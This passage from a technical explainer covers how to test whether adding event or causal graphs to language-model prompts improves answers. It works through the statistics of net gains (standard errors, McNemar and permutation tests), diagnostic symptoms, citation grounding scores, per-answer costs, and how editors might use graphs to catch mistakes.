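Adding a graph fixes some answers and breaks others. Let f be the share of questions that only the graph prompt gets right, b the share that only the text-only prompt gets right, and n the number of questions. Then

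net change = f − b

standard error = √((f + b − (f − b)²) / n)

The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the net change. Suppose the graph fixes 16.5% of answers and breaks 20.2%, roughly the rates that Jin and colleagues found for paraphrases. The net loss is 3.7 points, and with 8,000 questions the standard error is

√((0.165 + 0.202 − 0.037²) / 8,000) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 points. Smaller tests give a much less certain answer:

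| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval around −3.7 | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.7 | −5.0 to −2.4 | Over 99% |
| 1,024 | 1.9 | −7.4 to 0.0 | About 50% |
| 500 | 2.7 | −9.0 to +1.6 | About 28% |

An engineer who tested only 500 questions would probably conclude that the graph made no difference. They would need about 2,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

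The number of questions a test needs depends on how many answers the graph changes, as well as on the net loss. If the graph fixed 2% of answers and broke 5.7%, the loss would still be 3.7 points, but the standard error with 500 questions would be only 1.2 points. A pilot to estimate both rates is therefore worth running before choosing the size of the test.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Over three runs of the same instructions, Qwen3.5's answers changed on 111 of Sun and colleagues' 1,162 puzzles. With the graph procedure, they changed on 48. Running the text-only prompt twice gives a useful estimate of this variation.

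Across the three runs, adding the graph corrected 141 wrong answers and made 62 correct answers wrong. Sun and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares those two counts and excludes answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. The gain was statistically significant in two runs but not in the third (p = 0.22). Anyone who had done only the third run might have dismissed a real improvement.

The formula is for right-or-wrong answers. For summary scores, Jiang and colleagues' permutation test is more flexible. It takes the difference in score for each item, randomly flips the signs of these differences 10,000 times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Both methods assume that the items are independent. If the newspaper asks ten questions about each story, one bad graph could spoil all ten answers, so the analysis should flip the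 signs for all of a story's questions together or resample whole stories.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The gain vanishes with a better baseline | A poor text-only prompt or training set-up | Tune both conditions equally |
| Shuffled edges help as much as real ones | Event names, extra text or a shift towards one answer | Compare with the nodes-only list, and score "yes" and "no" questions separately |
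| Only gold graphs help | Extraction errors, or knowledge that the annotators added | Correct extracted graphs using only what the passage states |
| The steps cite edges absent from the graph | Guesses from general knowledge, or edges inferred from the passage | Check each cited edge against the graph and the passage |
| The graph helps only with written steps | Extra computation | Give the text-only prompt the same number of tokens |

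The causes can overlap. For example, a graph with shuffled edges might help both because its event names are useful and because it makes the model say "no" more often. In Nguyen and colleagues' nodes-only test, a list of concepts gave most of the AMR's apparent benefit, which is a reason to check the names first.

Part of a gold graph's advantage may come from inferences its annotators added. To keep most of those inferences out, someone can correct the extracted graph using only what the passage states. If the corrected graph keeps the advantage, improving extraction is worthwhile.

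Jiang and colleagues score a model's citations as

grounding = |C ∩ S| / |C|

where C is the set of items the model cites and S the set that its input actually supports. If an answer about the bridge cites R1, R2 and R9, and the graph has no R9, the score is 2/3. An answer with no citations scores 0. Their prompt listed the items the model was allowed to cite, which makes a high score easier to get. A perfect score also doesn't prove that the model used the edges. The shuffled graph is a better test of that.

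### What the graph costs

Extraction is a cost per article, while longer prompts and answers are costs per question. If extraction costs E and readers ask k questions about an article, the extra cost of each answer is

E/k + (extra input tokens × input price) + (extra output tokens × output price)

Suppose extraction costs $0.03 an article, as it did when Eirew and colleagues had GPT-4o write a whole graph at once. The graph adds 500 tokens to the prompt, and the steps add 300 to the answer. With invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the cost of each answer rises as follows:

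| Extra cost, in cents | One question per article | Fifty questions per article |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 3.00 | 0.06 |
| Longer prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Longer answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 3.40 | 0.46 |

Extraction accounts for most of the cost when each article gets one question, but the written reasoning steps cost more when it gets fifty. The cost of extraction also depends on the method. Xu and Fu's method asks the model about each pair of variables, at most 21 pairs in their small graphs but 325 in a news graph with 26 events. Eirew and colleagues' pairwise version cost $0.70 per document, which is still 1.4 cents per answer when spread over fifty questions.

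A longer prompt is manageable for one story, but not for a large collection of linked documents. In Finkelshtein and colleagues' random-edge test, including neighbours up to two steps away made the prompt exceed the model's limit on three of the seven datasets. Longer answers are not necessarily better either. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the model reasoned in prose for 47,000 characters, left out an edge and got the answer wrong.

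A graph that doesn't improve accuracy can still be worth keeping if people use it to find mistakes. Each edge should link to the sentence that supports it, so that an editor who sees "protest enables reopening" with no supporting sentence knows to check that edge. Checking the graph is most useful when the articles are long and a wrong answer would have serious consequences, especially if a program computes the answer from the corrected graph.

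The engineer can also test this by giving editors the same answers with and without graphs and recording how many mistakes they catch and how long they take. Suppose the model gets 85 of 100 answers right either way, and the editors catch 5 of the 15 mistakes without graphs and 9 with them. The published answers would then be 90% right without graphs and 94% right with them, provided the editors didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. If the editors catch no more mistakes with graphs, linking each answer to the relevant sentences would take less work.
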